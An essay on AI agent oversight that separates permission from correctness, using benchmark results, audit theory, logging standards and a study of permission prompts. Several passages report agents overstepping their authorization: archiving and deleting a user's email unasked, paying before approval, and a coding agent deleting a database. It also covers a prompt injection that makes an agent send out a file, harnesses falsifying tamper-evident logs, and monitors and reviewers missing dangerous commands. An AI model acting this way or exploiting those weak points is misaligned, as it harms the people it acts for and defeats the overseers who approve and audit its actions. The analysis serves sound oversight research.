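# Procedural authorization and substantive correctness in the oversight of AI agent decisions

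## Permission and correctness as two separate questions

Procedural authorization and substantive correctness are two standards for judging a decision. A decision is procedurally authorized when someone entitled to permit it did so through the required steps. It is substantively correct when it is right on the merits, whoever permitted it. Lawyers have argued for decades about how the two relate when courts supervise government agencies. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that produce text and also use tools to take actions, such as sending messages, changing files or paying money.

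Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department proposes to pay a supplier's invoice, a manager approves it, and the payment goes through. The payment was authorized if the company's rules let the manager approve sums of that size and she approved this specific payment. Whether it was correct is a separate question, which accountants usually answer with a three-way match, comparing the invoice line by line with the purchase order and the receipt for the goods. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, includes such a match for six invoices. An agent passes only if it posts exactly the invoices that match and its list of discrepancies is exact. Approval is not part of the criterion. In one variant, a late correction for rejected units turns one invoice into a discrepancy. If a manager had approved that invoice before the correction, her approval would still be valid, but the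 payment would be wrong.

Authorization is permission for a specific action, given by someone entitled to give it. An approval is only a reviewer's recorded "yes" to a proposed action. It amounts to authorization if the reviewer had the power to approve the action and the agent then did what she approved. A junior clerk who clicks to approve a payment above his limit has given an approval but not authorization. Access is not authorization either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that an agent's ability to delete files does not give it permission to delete them.

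A decision is procedurally regular if it was made by following the announced steps and those steps are applied in the same way to every case. A payment can be authorized but irregular, as when a firm's owner approves a friend's invoice without the matching check required for every other supplier's invoices.

A decision is substantively correct if it is right by a standard that does not depend on how the decision was reached. Paying twice for the same thing, for example, is wrong no matter who approved it. Agents with wallets often make this mistake. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), simulated sellers tried 108 times to charge an agent again for data it had already paid for, and the agent paid in 52 of those cases.

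Assurance is justified confidence that a decision is right, and people can feel safe without it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes how this can happen in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS says that organizations and the people they decide about may come to believe that a human operator will catch every anomaly, though adding a human to a process does not by itself produce better outcomes.

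### The four combinations

Since a decision can have or lack each property, there are four possibilities. For the supplier's invoice they look like this:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorized** | The manager approves the invoice, and the goods arrived as billed. | The manager approves the invoice, but a third of the goods never arrived. |
| **Unauthorized** | The agent pays before the manager has answered, and the invoice is correct. | The agent pays before the manager has answered, and the invoice is a duplicate. |

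One simulated loan task provides examples of three of the four combinations of authorization and correctness, and nearly provides the fourth. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four AI models on 50 banking tasks, half of which included a simulated manager who grants or denies requests through an approval queue. In this task, a customer has sold a truck, and the agent must pay off the truck loan, bring a credit line up to date and divide the remaining $10,105.91. The customer wants to keep some of it for payroll but has not said how much. In one attempt, the agent asked, waited, learned that the figure was $6,000, and put the other $4,105.91 toward the credit line. This allocation was both authorized and correct. In another attempt, the same model noted that no payroll figure existed but still moved the whole sum to the customer's operating account, which was neither authorized nor correct.

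The correct loan payoff was $33,953.34, and GPT-6.1 Sol paid exactly that in all eight of its attempts. In five of them, however, it held an approval for $33,973.81, so the payment was correct but unauthorized under the bank's rule that the amounts must match. An agent that paid the approved amount would have had full authorization and overpaid the loan by $20.47. Some firms would accept that approval to pay a sum also covers paying twenty dollars less. That is a question about what the approval covers, and calculating the loan balance cannot settle it.

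The same combinations occur outside simulated banks. Zhang and colleagues open with a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes some itself, and all of them turn out to be unimportant, so its action was unauthorized but correct as far as her mailbox was concerned. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, recounts a case that was neither authorized nor correct, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted 1,206 executive records from the database of an investor who had written his key constraints in capital letters.

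The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US federal agencies to class a payment as "technically improper" if the right recipient got the right amount but the agency broke a statute or regulation in paying it, for instance by paying without a legally required signature. OMB's guidance also describes the reverse, in which an agency runs every eligibility check it can before paying a benefit and the application looks correct, but the payment is too high because the agency had no access to the applicant's latest income. *Improper Payments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, reports that agencies estimated $8.4 billion of technically improper payments and $153.1 billion of overpayments for fiscal year 2025. The totals do not separate overpayments that passed every required check from those where somebody skipped one, so they do not show how often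 payments that followed procedure were wrong. Agencies could not tell whether another $14.3 billion of payments were proper.

An approval log, which lists who approved what and when, can at best show whether an action was permitted. It cannot show whether the action was correct, because a manager's approval of a false invoice leaves the same entry as her approval of a correct one. Huang imagines a log with forty-seven green lights and no sign of where they lead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how permitted steps can lead to a forbidden result. An agent asks to use a permitted tool to send a file called report.csv to an auditor, who is an approved recipient. The file name is unremarkable, but the agent has earlier read a vendor's note with malicious instructions hidden in it, and sending the file completes a sequence that the user's policy forbids.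 Even permission is ambiguous in this case, since the reviewer permitted the step but the user had ruled out the whole sequence.

Conversely, a bank ledger shows how much was transferred but not whether the transfer was approved. In one attempt at another of Rupawalla's tasks, Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 while its request was still pending and only $43,650 had approval. In a second attempt, it waited for the approval and then transferred the same amount. Only the approval queue distinguishes the two attempts.

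Zhang and colleagues ran 286 tasks on 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and supporting software, 6,864 runs in all, and judged separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it overstepped what the user had authorized. By their counts, the agent finished within its authorization in 74.6% of runs, finished but overstepped in 17.6%, neither finished nor overstepped in 6.3%, and overstepped without finishing in 1.5%. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the finished runs and about 20% of the unfinished ones. A user who knew that an agent had finished the task could therefore infer almost nothing about whether it had stayed within its authorization.

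This is evidence that the two properties are distinct in practice, but it supports little beyond that. Finishing a task is a weaker standard than getting it right. The tasks also had no approval step, only a simulated user who answered if the agent chose to ask, so the numbers measure how agents behave when left to themselves, not the value of a reviewer's approval.

### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

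Whether following a procedure can guarantee a right result depends on the kind of decision. The standard classification comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about the just distribution of goods in a society. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) classifies procedures by whether there is a criterion for the right outcome that is independent of the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to reach that outcome.

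Perfect procedural justice has both an independent criterion for a fair outcome and a procedure that reliably meets it. When several people want to share a cake equally, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. The criterion, equal slices, is set before the cake is cut. The procedure reliably meets it if the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as he can get, because equal slices give him the largest last piece. Rawls thought such procedures rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

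In imperfect procedural justice, there is a criterion for the correct outcome but no procedure that guarantees it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of trial rules always achieves this. A court can follow the law carefully, conduct the case fairly and still convict an innocent man.

Pure procedural justice has no independent criterion for the right outcome. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever distribution of money results is fair. The same is true of a fair lottery. Rawls adds that somebody must actually carry out the procedure. A distribution isn't fair just because a series of fair bets *could* have produced it, since almost any distribution could have come about that way.

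Most of what agents do falls under the imperfect kind. Paying invoices, correcting records, changing software and answering customers have standards of correctness that exist before anyone approves anything, and no known set of steps always meets them. A narrower property may have a perfect procedure, and it is easy to mistake that property for the one that matters. For example, bank software that blocks any transfer that differs from the approved sum would be a perfect procedure for making payments match approvals, but in the truck case it would have blocked the correct payoff and let the wrong one through. In another example, from Rupawalla, agents had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. All 32 attempts paid out exactly $40,000, so a check on the total would have passed every one, but in 15 of them one partner received $165 too much at the expense of the other two.

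A few decisions lie closer to the pure kind, and for these the two questions partly merge. Nothing in the truck customer's file determines how much he should keep for payroll, and a figure is right because he names it. Rupawalla's grading reflects this: an agent that guesses $6,000 without asking fails, even though the customer would have given that figure. As with the bets, someone must actually carry out the procedure. When the principal (the person the agent acts for) is free to decide as he likes, his permission is part of what makes the result correct. The loan payoff is different because neither the customer's agreement nor a manager's can change what he owes.

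### Courts and specialist agencies

Judges faced the problem of overseeing specialists long before AI. In American law, an agency is a government body that Congress has given a task, such as making binding rules, granting licences and benefits, or penalizing people who break the law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, passed after the New Deal had greatly expanded the federal government, sets default procedures for agencies. To make a rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, invite public comment and respond to the significant comments. People harmed by a final decision can usually challenge it in court.

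According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), the Act lets courts set a decision aside on several separate grounds, including failure to follow a legally required procedure and lack of statutory authority. A court may also reject a decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice depends on whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained how the facts support its choice. Hard-look review is a demanding form of this test. The court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. It reviews the agency's record and stated reasons, and if these are inadequate, it usually annuls the decision or sends it back to the agency (a remand). It can order an agency to take an overdue action but cannot dictate how, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative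 Procedure Act (APA)*. However, since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide what statutes mean without deferring to the agency.

Courts show restraint elsewhere partly because judges are rarely experts in fields like toxicology or engineering. Courts are sometimes particularly deferential about scientific and technical predictions. A judge without the relevant expertise can check the steps and reasons behind a decision more easily than its result. A manager who must approve an agent's reconciliation of accounts but has no time to redo it is in much the same position.

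### When does procedure count as evidence?

When a payment is technically improper, OMB asks agencies to consider whether the broken rule was needed to get the right amount to the right person. If a signature was missing but the payment was right, OMB concludes that the signature was not necessary. This is true for that one payment, but any imperfect procedure will produce some right decisions with a step missing and some wrong ones with every step completed. A signature has value as evidence if signed payments are right more often than unsigned ones, and a single payment cannot show whether they are.

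The same holds for a reviewer's approval of an agent's request. A process is verified when someone has checked that its steps took place. The question is when a verified process raises the probability that the decision is right, that is, when P(right | process verified) > P(right).

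## What an approval record can prove

Anyone who wants to verify a process after the fact has to rely on records of it. Suppose a firm states that "a person approves every external email" that its AI agent sends. This is the main example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by Zhao and colleagues (2026). The sentence could mean several things, and some are much harder to prove than others:

| What the firm could try to show | Record that would settle it |
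|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step. | The configuration in force at the time |
| Somebody confirmed this email. | The log of the agent's chat window, if it is accurate |
| A person permitted this attachment to go to this recipient. | A log of permissions that the agent cannot alter, matched against the email that went out |
| The records include every email. | The log of a mail gateway that all outgoing email must pass through |
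| The person's decision governed what happened. | Delivery records for approved and rejected emails alike |
| The person understood the email. | None |

A configuration shows how the firm set the agent up, but it doesn't record any particular email. A logged click concerns a particular email, but the agent's own software often writes that log. A grant is stronger evidence because it permits a stated action and comes from a system the agent does not control. In the example, that system is an authorization server, which asks a signed-in person to approve a request and then issues a signed digital token that names the recipient and the attachment. The token identifies the attachment by its hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the file does.

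### Auditable claims

An auditor cannot check a vague claim. Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it fixes four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy that the actions must meet, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the necessary records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

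The claim "Our agent is safe" fails a test that comes from accounting. An auditor considering an assurance engagement first asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained.

A claim that every action of some kind met a policy can be contradicted, supported or undecidable. It is contradicted if the records establish that one such action broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing grant, establishing it requires that the log that should contain the grant be complete for the period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and each of those actions met the policy. For example, a thousand compliant emails support the firm's claim only if the auditor knows that the agent sent no others. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

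The definition extends an earlier framework for judging single actions. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that even a full record of an action may be useless to an auditor who cannot reconstruct the steps that led to it. An auditor who has only the final email cannot tell whether the agent sent it normally or retried until it got around a policy.

### The email claim in five states of evidence

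The firm's sentence does not mention a policy, a period or any records. Zhao and colleagues replace it with the claim that, in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under this policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email goes out. The new claim is narrower, since it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. The relevant records are the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Zhao and colleagues made up the log entries to teach the method.

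Suppose the auditor at first has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, and it also lets the agent email any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor cannot yet tell whether the claim about March is true.

With the three logs, the auditor can check individual emails. For email tx-19, the server logged at 10:02:11 that a user called Alvarez had approved a grant. Four seconds later, the gateway logged a delivery to the same recipient with the same hash. This email met the policy, but the claim about March holds only if every other delivery also matches a grant.

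Another email, tx-23, went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under Alvarez's account but no reference to a grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers the email. This one email contradicts the claim. Alvarez may well have wanted to send it, but the verdict is only that it lacked the permission P-7 requires.

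For a third email, tx-31, the agent's log again records no grant, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration, so the auditor cannot tell whether a grant existed. The verdict is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing. US agencies were in the same position with the payments they could not classify.

In the last state of evidence, the agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so editing an entry breaks the chain. The log lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email has no grant, but the auditor cannot conclude that the agent broke the policy until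 another record shows who sent it.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Zhao and colleagues prove that some kinds of evidence can never support such a claim. In their model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may leave out actions, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

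Take two worlds, w₁ and w₂, with identical records, and suppose that the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. The verdict depends only on the records, so it has to be the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁. If R(w) stands for the records in world w and V for the rule, then

R(w₁) = R(w₂) implies V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂)) = undecidable.

Evidence about agents therefore has to meet three conditions. First, there must be an independent record of the actions. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, and every email in it has a grant. The agent could have sent one more email without a grant and left it out of the log. The log would be the same either way, so the auditor cannot return "supported". The gateway's log removes the problem because the extra email would appear there.

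Authorization must also be tied to the action's arguments, meaning the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. If the only evidence of an approval comes from the agent's software, the records could be the same even if nobody gave it. An independent record that leaves out the recipient doesn't prove that the person approved this action, because they may have approved a different recipient.

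The third condition is completeness, which is easy to confuse with integrity. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and signatures and hash chains are good evidence of that. But they apply only to entries that exist, so if the agent never logged an email, every signature would still be valid.

All three conditions are necessary, but they may not be sufficient. For example, an auditor also has to know that no email can bypass the gateway. Some of the model's assumptions are also generous. One is that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account holder, which is false if a colleague used the holder's unlocked laptop. Another is that the audited party never invents entries.

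Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens without that last assumption. They made a harness, the software that calls tools for a model and usually writes the log, falsify its own hash-chained log. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several, the harness rejects them and prompts the model for a single call, but its log omits both the model's message and the rejection. In one set of tests, logs from 19 of 28 runs lacked calls that the model had made, either for this reason or for one other. The harness had rejected these calls, so the gaps did not hide any unauthorized actions, but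 the logs looked complete.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people whether the logs had been altered. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers kept a ledger, outside the harness, of the messages between the harness and the model, and checked the log and the ledger against each other. On runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

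Few developers can make this comparison with the software they use. Dai and colleagues looked at 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model classified the frameworks, and a model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the other partial credit.

### Whether the action follows the decision

An approval can be genuine and specific but have no effect on what the agent does. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested this with two requirements. If the reviewer rejects an action, it must not happen, even temporarily. If the reviewer approves an action, the agent must complete it within a set number of turns, provided it is still possible and its conditions still hold. Testing only one requirement would be misleading, because an agent that never acted would obey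 every rejection.

The first test examined the AI models themselves in a simulated shop where agents can cancel orders, change addresses and exchange goods. Each of three models ran twice from each of 100 decision points, once with the reviewer approving the action and once with the reviewer rejecting it. Scoring was based on changes in the shop's data, not on what the agent said it had done. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved actions, and none of the 300 rejected actions took effect. However, zero failures in 100 rejections per model is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%.

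GPT-6.1 Sol accounted for four of the seven unfinished cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 for three. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol cancelled an order and then asked again about a second cancellation the reviewer had already approved. In another, it reported a price difference and asked for confirmation, which may have been right. Deng and colleagues count such cases as unfinished but note that a new price can call for a new decision.

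The frameworks that run the models failed more often. To test them separately, Deng and colleagues kept the proposed actions and the decisions fixed. One framework, CrewAI, can pause a task while it waits for a person's decision. After pauses involving parallel or branching steps, it stored the approval but did not schedule the approved step again, so 336 of 672 approved actions never happened. None of the 672 rejected actions happened either. An auditor with only the approval log would see 672 approvals and could not tell which actions had been carried out. When the researchers fixed the scheduling in a copy of the software, all 672 approved actions went through. The runs were variations on 42 proposals, so they show that the software has a fault but not how often approvals get lost in practice.

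Another framework, Agno, carried out approvals that were out of date. The reviewer approved a bank transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Before the transfer went out, another authorized payment reduced the balance so much that the transfer no longer met the condition. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four such runs with each model. The record would contain a real approval for exactly this transfer, so an auditor would also need the balance at the moment of payment to see that the condition wasn't met.

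Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows on n8n, a platform where people link apps into automatic sequences. They selected 100 with approval paths they could interpret, and in 59 they could compare what happened after "Approve" and after "Reject". Four of the 59 carried out the action after "Reject". Three never checked the reviewer's choice and went on to send a customer a reply, queue a video for production or publish a social media post. The researchers intercepted the outside services, so nothing actually went out. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved", so anyone who read the status later would have seen an approval that the reviewer had refused to give.

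All four workflows contained an approval step, so a check of their configuration would have passed them. The sample is small, with a 95% interval for the failure rate of 2.7% to 16.2%, and Deng and colleagues do not offer the rate as an estimate for deployed systems in general. But a firm can easily test for this fault by rejecting an action and checking whether it happens anyway. It can also prevent some failures by checking for permission at the point where the action takes effect. In the email example, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mail gateway check for a valid grant before delivering a message.

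### Proving that a rule was applied

Well before there were AI agents, people were looking for ways to prove that a procedure had taken place. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) discusses software that makes decisions such as which tax returns to audit. A tax authority can't publish its selection rule, because cheats would exploit it. But if the rule is secret, a taxpayer can't know whether she was selected by the rule or by an official on a whim. The paper's goal is to let the authority prove procedural regularity without publishing the rule.

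The main tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The authority computes a short code from its secret rule and publishes the code before it makes any decisions. Nobody can work out the rule from the code. If the authority later has to disclose the rule to a court, it also hands over a key that lets the court check that the rule matches the commitment. For each decision, the authority makes three commitments: A to the rule, B to the facts of the case and C to the outcome. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the facts in B gives the outcome in C. The proof doesn't reveal the rule, the facts or the outcome. If A is the same for every taxpayer, the authority used the same rule for all of them.

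The proof works equally well for a bad rule. If the authority had committed in advance to auditing everybody whose surname begins with K, it could prove that it had followed that rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that showing a procedure to be well justified is a separate challenge from showing that it was regular.

How much that matters depends on the kind of decision. Their main case study is the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 green cards a year. Leaving eligibility aside, the right winners are whichever ones a fair draw produces, as with Rawls's fair bets. A proof that the draw followed the announced rules and that nobody controlled the random numbers therefore also proves that the result is right. A tax audit or a supplier's invoice is different, because whether the money is owed does not depend on the procedure followed.

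The same tools can sometimes prove that a decision meets a substantive standard. For example, a lender could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her gender had been different. But someone must be able to state the standard as a computation, and the computation may miss what people care about. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to the paper, Kim (2017) argues that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code, so constraints on the code cannot guarantee that bias is absent.

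This method is harder to apply to human approval because it needs a rule that a computer can run again. A computer can recheck whether an email has a matching grant, but it cannot rerun whatever led Alvarez to approve the grant. A proof can therefore take the approval as an input, but it cannot show that approving was a sensible response to the email.

Kroll and colleagues also consider what to do if the authority destroys its key, so that nobody can open the envelope. An oversight body might then assume the worst about the contents, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. Zhao and colleagues are more cautious and call a claim undecidable when a log is missing. That describes the evidence more accurately, but a firm that faces no penalty for an undecidable verdict has little reason to preserve logs that might contradict its claims.

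### Laws and draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Not every agent will count as high-risk. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A firm could keep a long log in the agent's own software and still be unable to support its claim about emails. Article 14, on human oversight, concerns the overseer's understanding, and a log of confirmations is not evidence of that.

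The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has more specific drafts, of which the most relevant is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026). It states that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not authorization by itself, and that the system must tie it to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. It also describes tokens valid for only one transaction, so that nobody can reuse one for a larger amount. An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version in September 2026. The draft is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

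Its requirements for logs have a gap. Audit records must be tamper-evident and include the agent, the person it acts for, the action requested and the decision on it. But Zhao and colleagues note that the minimum fields do not include the action's arguments. A log could therefore meet the minimum if it recorded that the server allowed an email but not who received it. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a companion standard that would help, in which a signed record commits to the exact request that the system sent after authorization.

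In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the services an agent uses record each request as they receive it, regardless of what the agent reports. The records are stored separately from the agent. In one of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-refundable business-class ticket after three agents have passed the request along. Linked records from each party could show which agent was at fault. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their design does not cover a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude in every role.

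The US government's standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it released a concept paper on identity and authorization for AI agents (NIST, 2026), and by November it had received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published a summary of the comments and is still taking feedback. A separate NIST draft on documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for an approval step.

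Practice lags behind the drafts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that few documented deployments reliably let people trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

### A perfect record

Suppose the firm had everything that these proposals ask for: a gateway that no email can bypass, complete logs from independent writers, and a matching grant for every delivery in March. It could then prove that someone using the right account had permitted each attachment to go to its recipient. With similar records of rejections, it could also prove that the agent had obeyed them. This would rule out errors that arise between the approval and the action, such as a changed address or a swapped file. It would also rule out some corrections,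 like the one in the truck loan task, where only the agent that departed from its approval paid the right amount.

The firm still could not prove that Alvarez understood the email. Zhao and colleagues argue that such proof is impossible because different histories can leave identical records. The authorization server logs the same approval at 10:02:11 whether Alvarez read the attachment first or approved it unopened. More data, such as how long the document was open on the screen, could distinguish some histories from others, but people can leave a document open without reading it, or read it without noticing that it names the wrong client.

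The firm also could not prove that it was right to send the email. If the attachment contained another client's confidential papers, the matching hash would prove only that the agent had sent exactly the file Alvarez mistakenly approved. A perfect record makes it nearly certain that the process took place, but verifying the process may not raise the probability that sending the email was right. Whether it does depends largely on how much more likely Alvarez is to approve an email that should be sent than one that should not.

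## How much an approval says about whether a decision is right

Let a be the chance that a reviewer approves a right decision and b the chance that she approves a wrong one. Suppose that Alvarez has a = 0.95 and b = 0.19, and that 1 in 20 of the emails the agent proposes should not go out. Of 2,000 proposed emails, she approves 1,805 of the 1,900 right ones and 19 of the 100 wrong ones. The odds that an email is right are 19 to 1 before her review and 1,805 to 19, or 95 to 1, among the emails she approves. Her approval multiplies the odds by five, which is a divided by b.

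Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

P(right | approved) / P(wrong | approved) = P(right) / P(wrong) × a/b.

The evidential weight of an approval is the ratio a/b, where a is the probability that the reviewer approves a right decision and b is the probability that she approves a wrong one. If a and b are about equal, the reviewer is a rubber stamp, and her approval barely changes the odds that the decision is right. Someone who approves everything is a rubber stamp, and so is someone who tosses a coin over each request, even if she has rejected hundreds of them. A signed grant from an independent server can make it certain that Alvarez approved an email, but if her a and b are equal, the email is as likely to be wrong as it was before she saw it.

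The weight of an approval, a/b, does not measure how well a reviewer protects against wrong decisions. A reviewer who approves 10% of right decisions (a = 0.10) and 1% of wrong ones (b = 0.01) gives approvals a weight of ten. She stops 99% of the wrong decisions, but she also stops 90% of the right ones. A firm therefore needs to know both a and b, not just their ratio.

A reviewer's overall approval rate isn't enough to determine a, the share of right decisions she approves, or b, the share of wrong decisions she approves. If a share p of decisions is wrong, she approves a fraction (1 − p)a + pb of all decisions. Suppose 1% are wrong and she approves 97% overall. She might be catching every error, with a at about 0.98, or none, with a at about 0.97. The same doubt arises about judges who approve most of the warrants they see. To measure b, someone has to show the reviewer decisions known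 to be wrong and count how many she approves.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In "auto mode", a separate AI model checks the riskier actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in this mode, and gave the evidence for the change.

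Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve the prompts by reflex. The contrast is weaker evidence than the company's experiment, since careful people would also approve 97% of prompts if nearly all the commands were harmless, and a user may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

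Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, so b, the share who did not refuse, was 0.864. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

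Anthropic does not report how often the testers approved harmless commands. If they approved 97% of them, close to the approval rate among ordinary users, an approval had a weight of 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. If 1 command in 100 is wrong, a reviewer with these approval rates who sees 10,000 commands approves 9,603 of the 9,900 right ones and about 86 of the 100 wrong ones. The error rate is then about 0.9% among approved commands, compared with 1% among all commands. The assumed 97% hardly matters, because even a reviewer who approved every harmless command would only lower the error rate to 0.87%.

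The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a stayed at 0.97, the weight of an approval fell from 1.17 to 1.02, so by then an approval gave almost no reason to think a command was safe.

The figure warrants caution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer this result. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and real mistakes are often subtler than the planted commands. It is hard to say whether these differences raise or lower the figure overall. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since 143 out of 1,053 gives a 95% interval of roughly 12%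 to 16%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the comparison was not randomized, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. It also covers only flagged sessions, which an AI model then graded.

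The automated check also has an a and a b. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. Combined with the 11% of planted commands that the check allowed, this gives a weight of about 9, which would lower an error rate of 1% to about 0.11%. The figure is rough because the two rates come from different versions and different sets of actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the earlier version missed 17%, which gives a weight of just under 6. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that it missed 81.0% of overreaching actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks, which they attribute to the different workload. The weight of an approval depends on the kind of case as well as on the reviewer.

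In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but mistook something that looked like approval for the user's consent to that specific action. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a piece of work without agreeing to the drastic command it chose for the job. Anthropic said this version of the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and was arguably a step backwards for someone who actually read every prompt.

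### What a second reviewer adds

If a person and an automated check both review each command, one might expect the person to catch a fair share of what the check misses. The figures from the experiment show otherwise:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 |

People and the software check together stopped 943 commands, while the check alone stopped 937. If their errors had been independent, people would have blocked 13.6% of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 16, but they blocked 6. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce, which suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to catch.

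For two reviewers in a row, the weights multiply, but the second has to be measured on decisions that the first has already approved:

combined weight = (a₁/b₁) × (a₂′/b₂′).

Here b₂′ is the chance that the second reviewer approves a wrong decision that got past the first, and a₂′ is the same chance for a right decision. When people reviewed commands after the automated check, they approved 110 of the 116 dangerous ones it had allowed, so b₂′ is 0.95. With a₂′ at 0.97, a person's approval multiplies the odds that the decision is right by only 1.02. At these rates, having a person also review 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, would stop fewer than one more dangerous command and about 300 harmless ones. Adding the check after a person is far more useful, because it allowed only 110 of the 910 dangerous commands that people had approved, which gives its approval a weight of about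 8.

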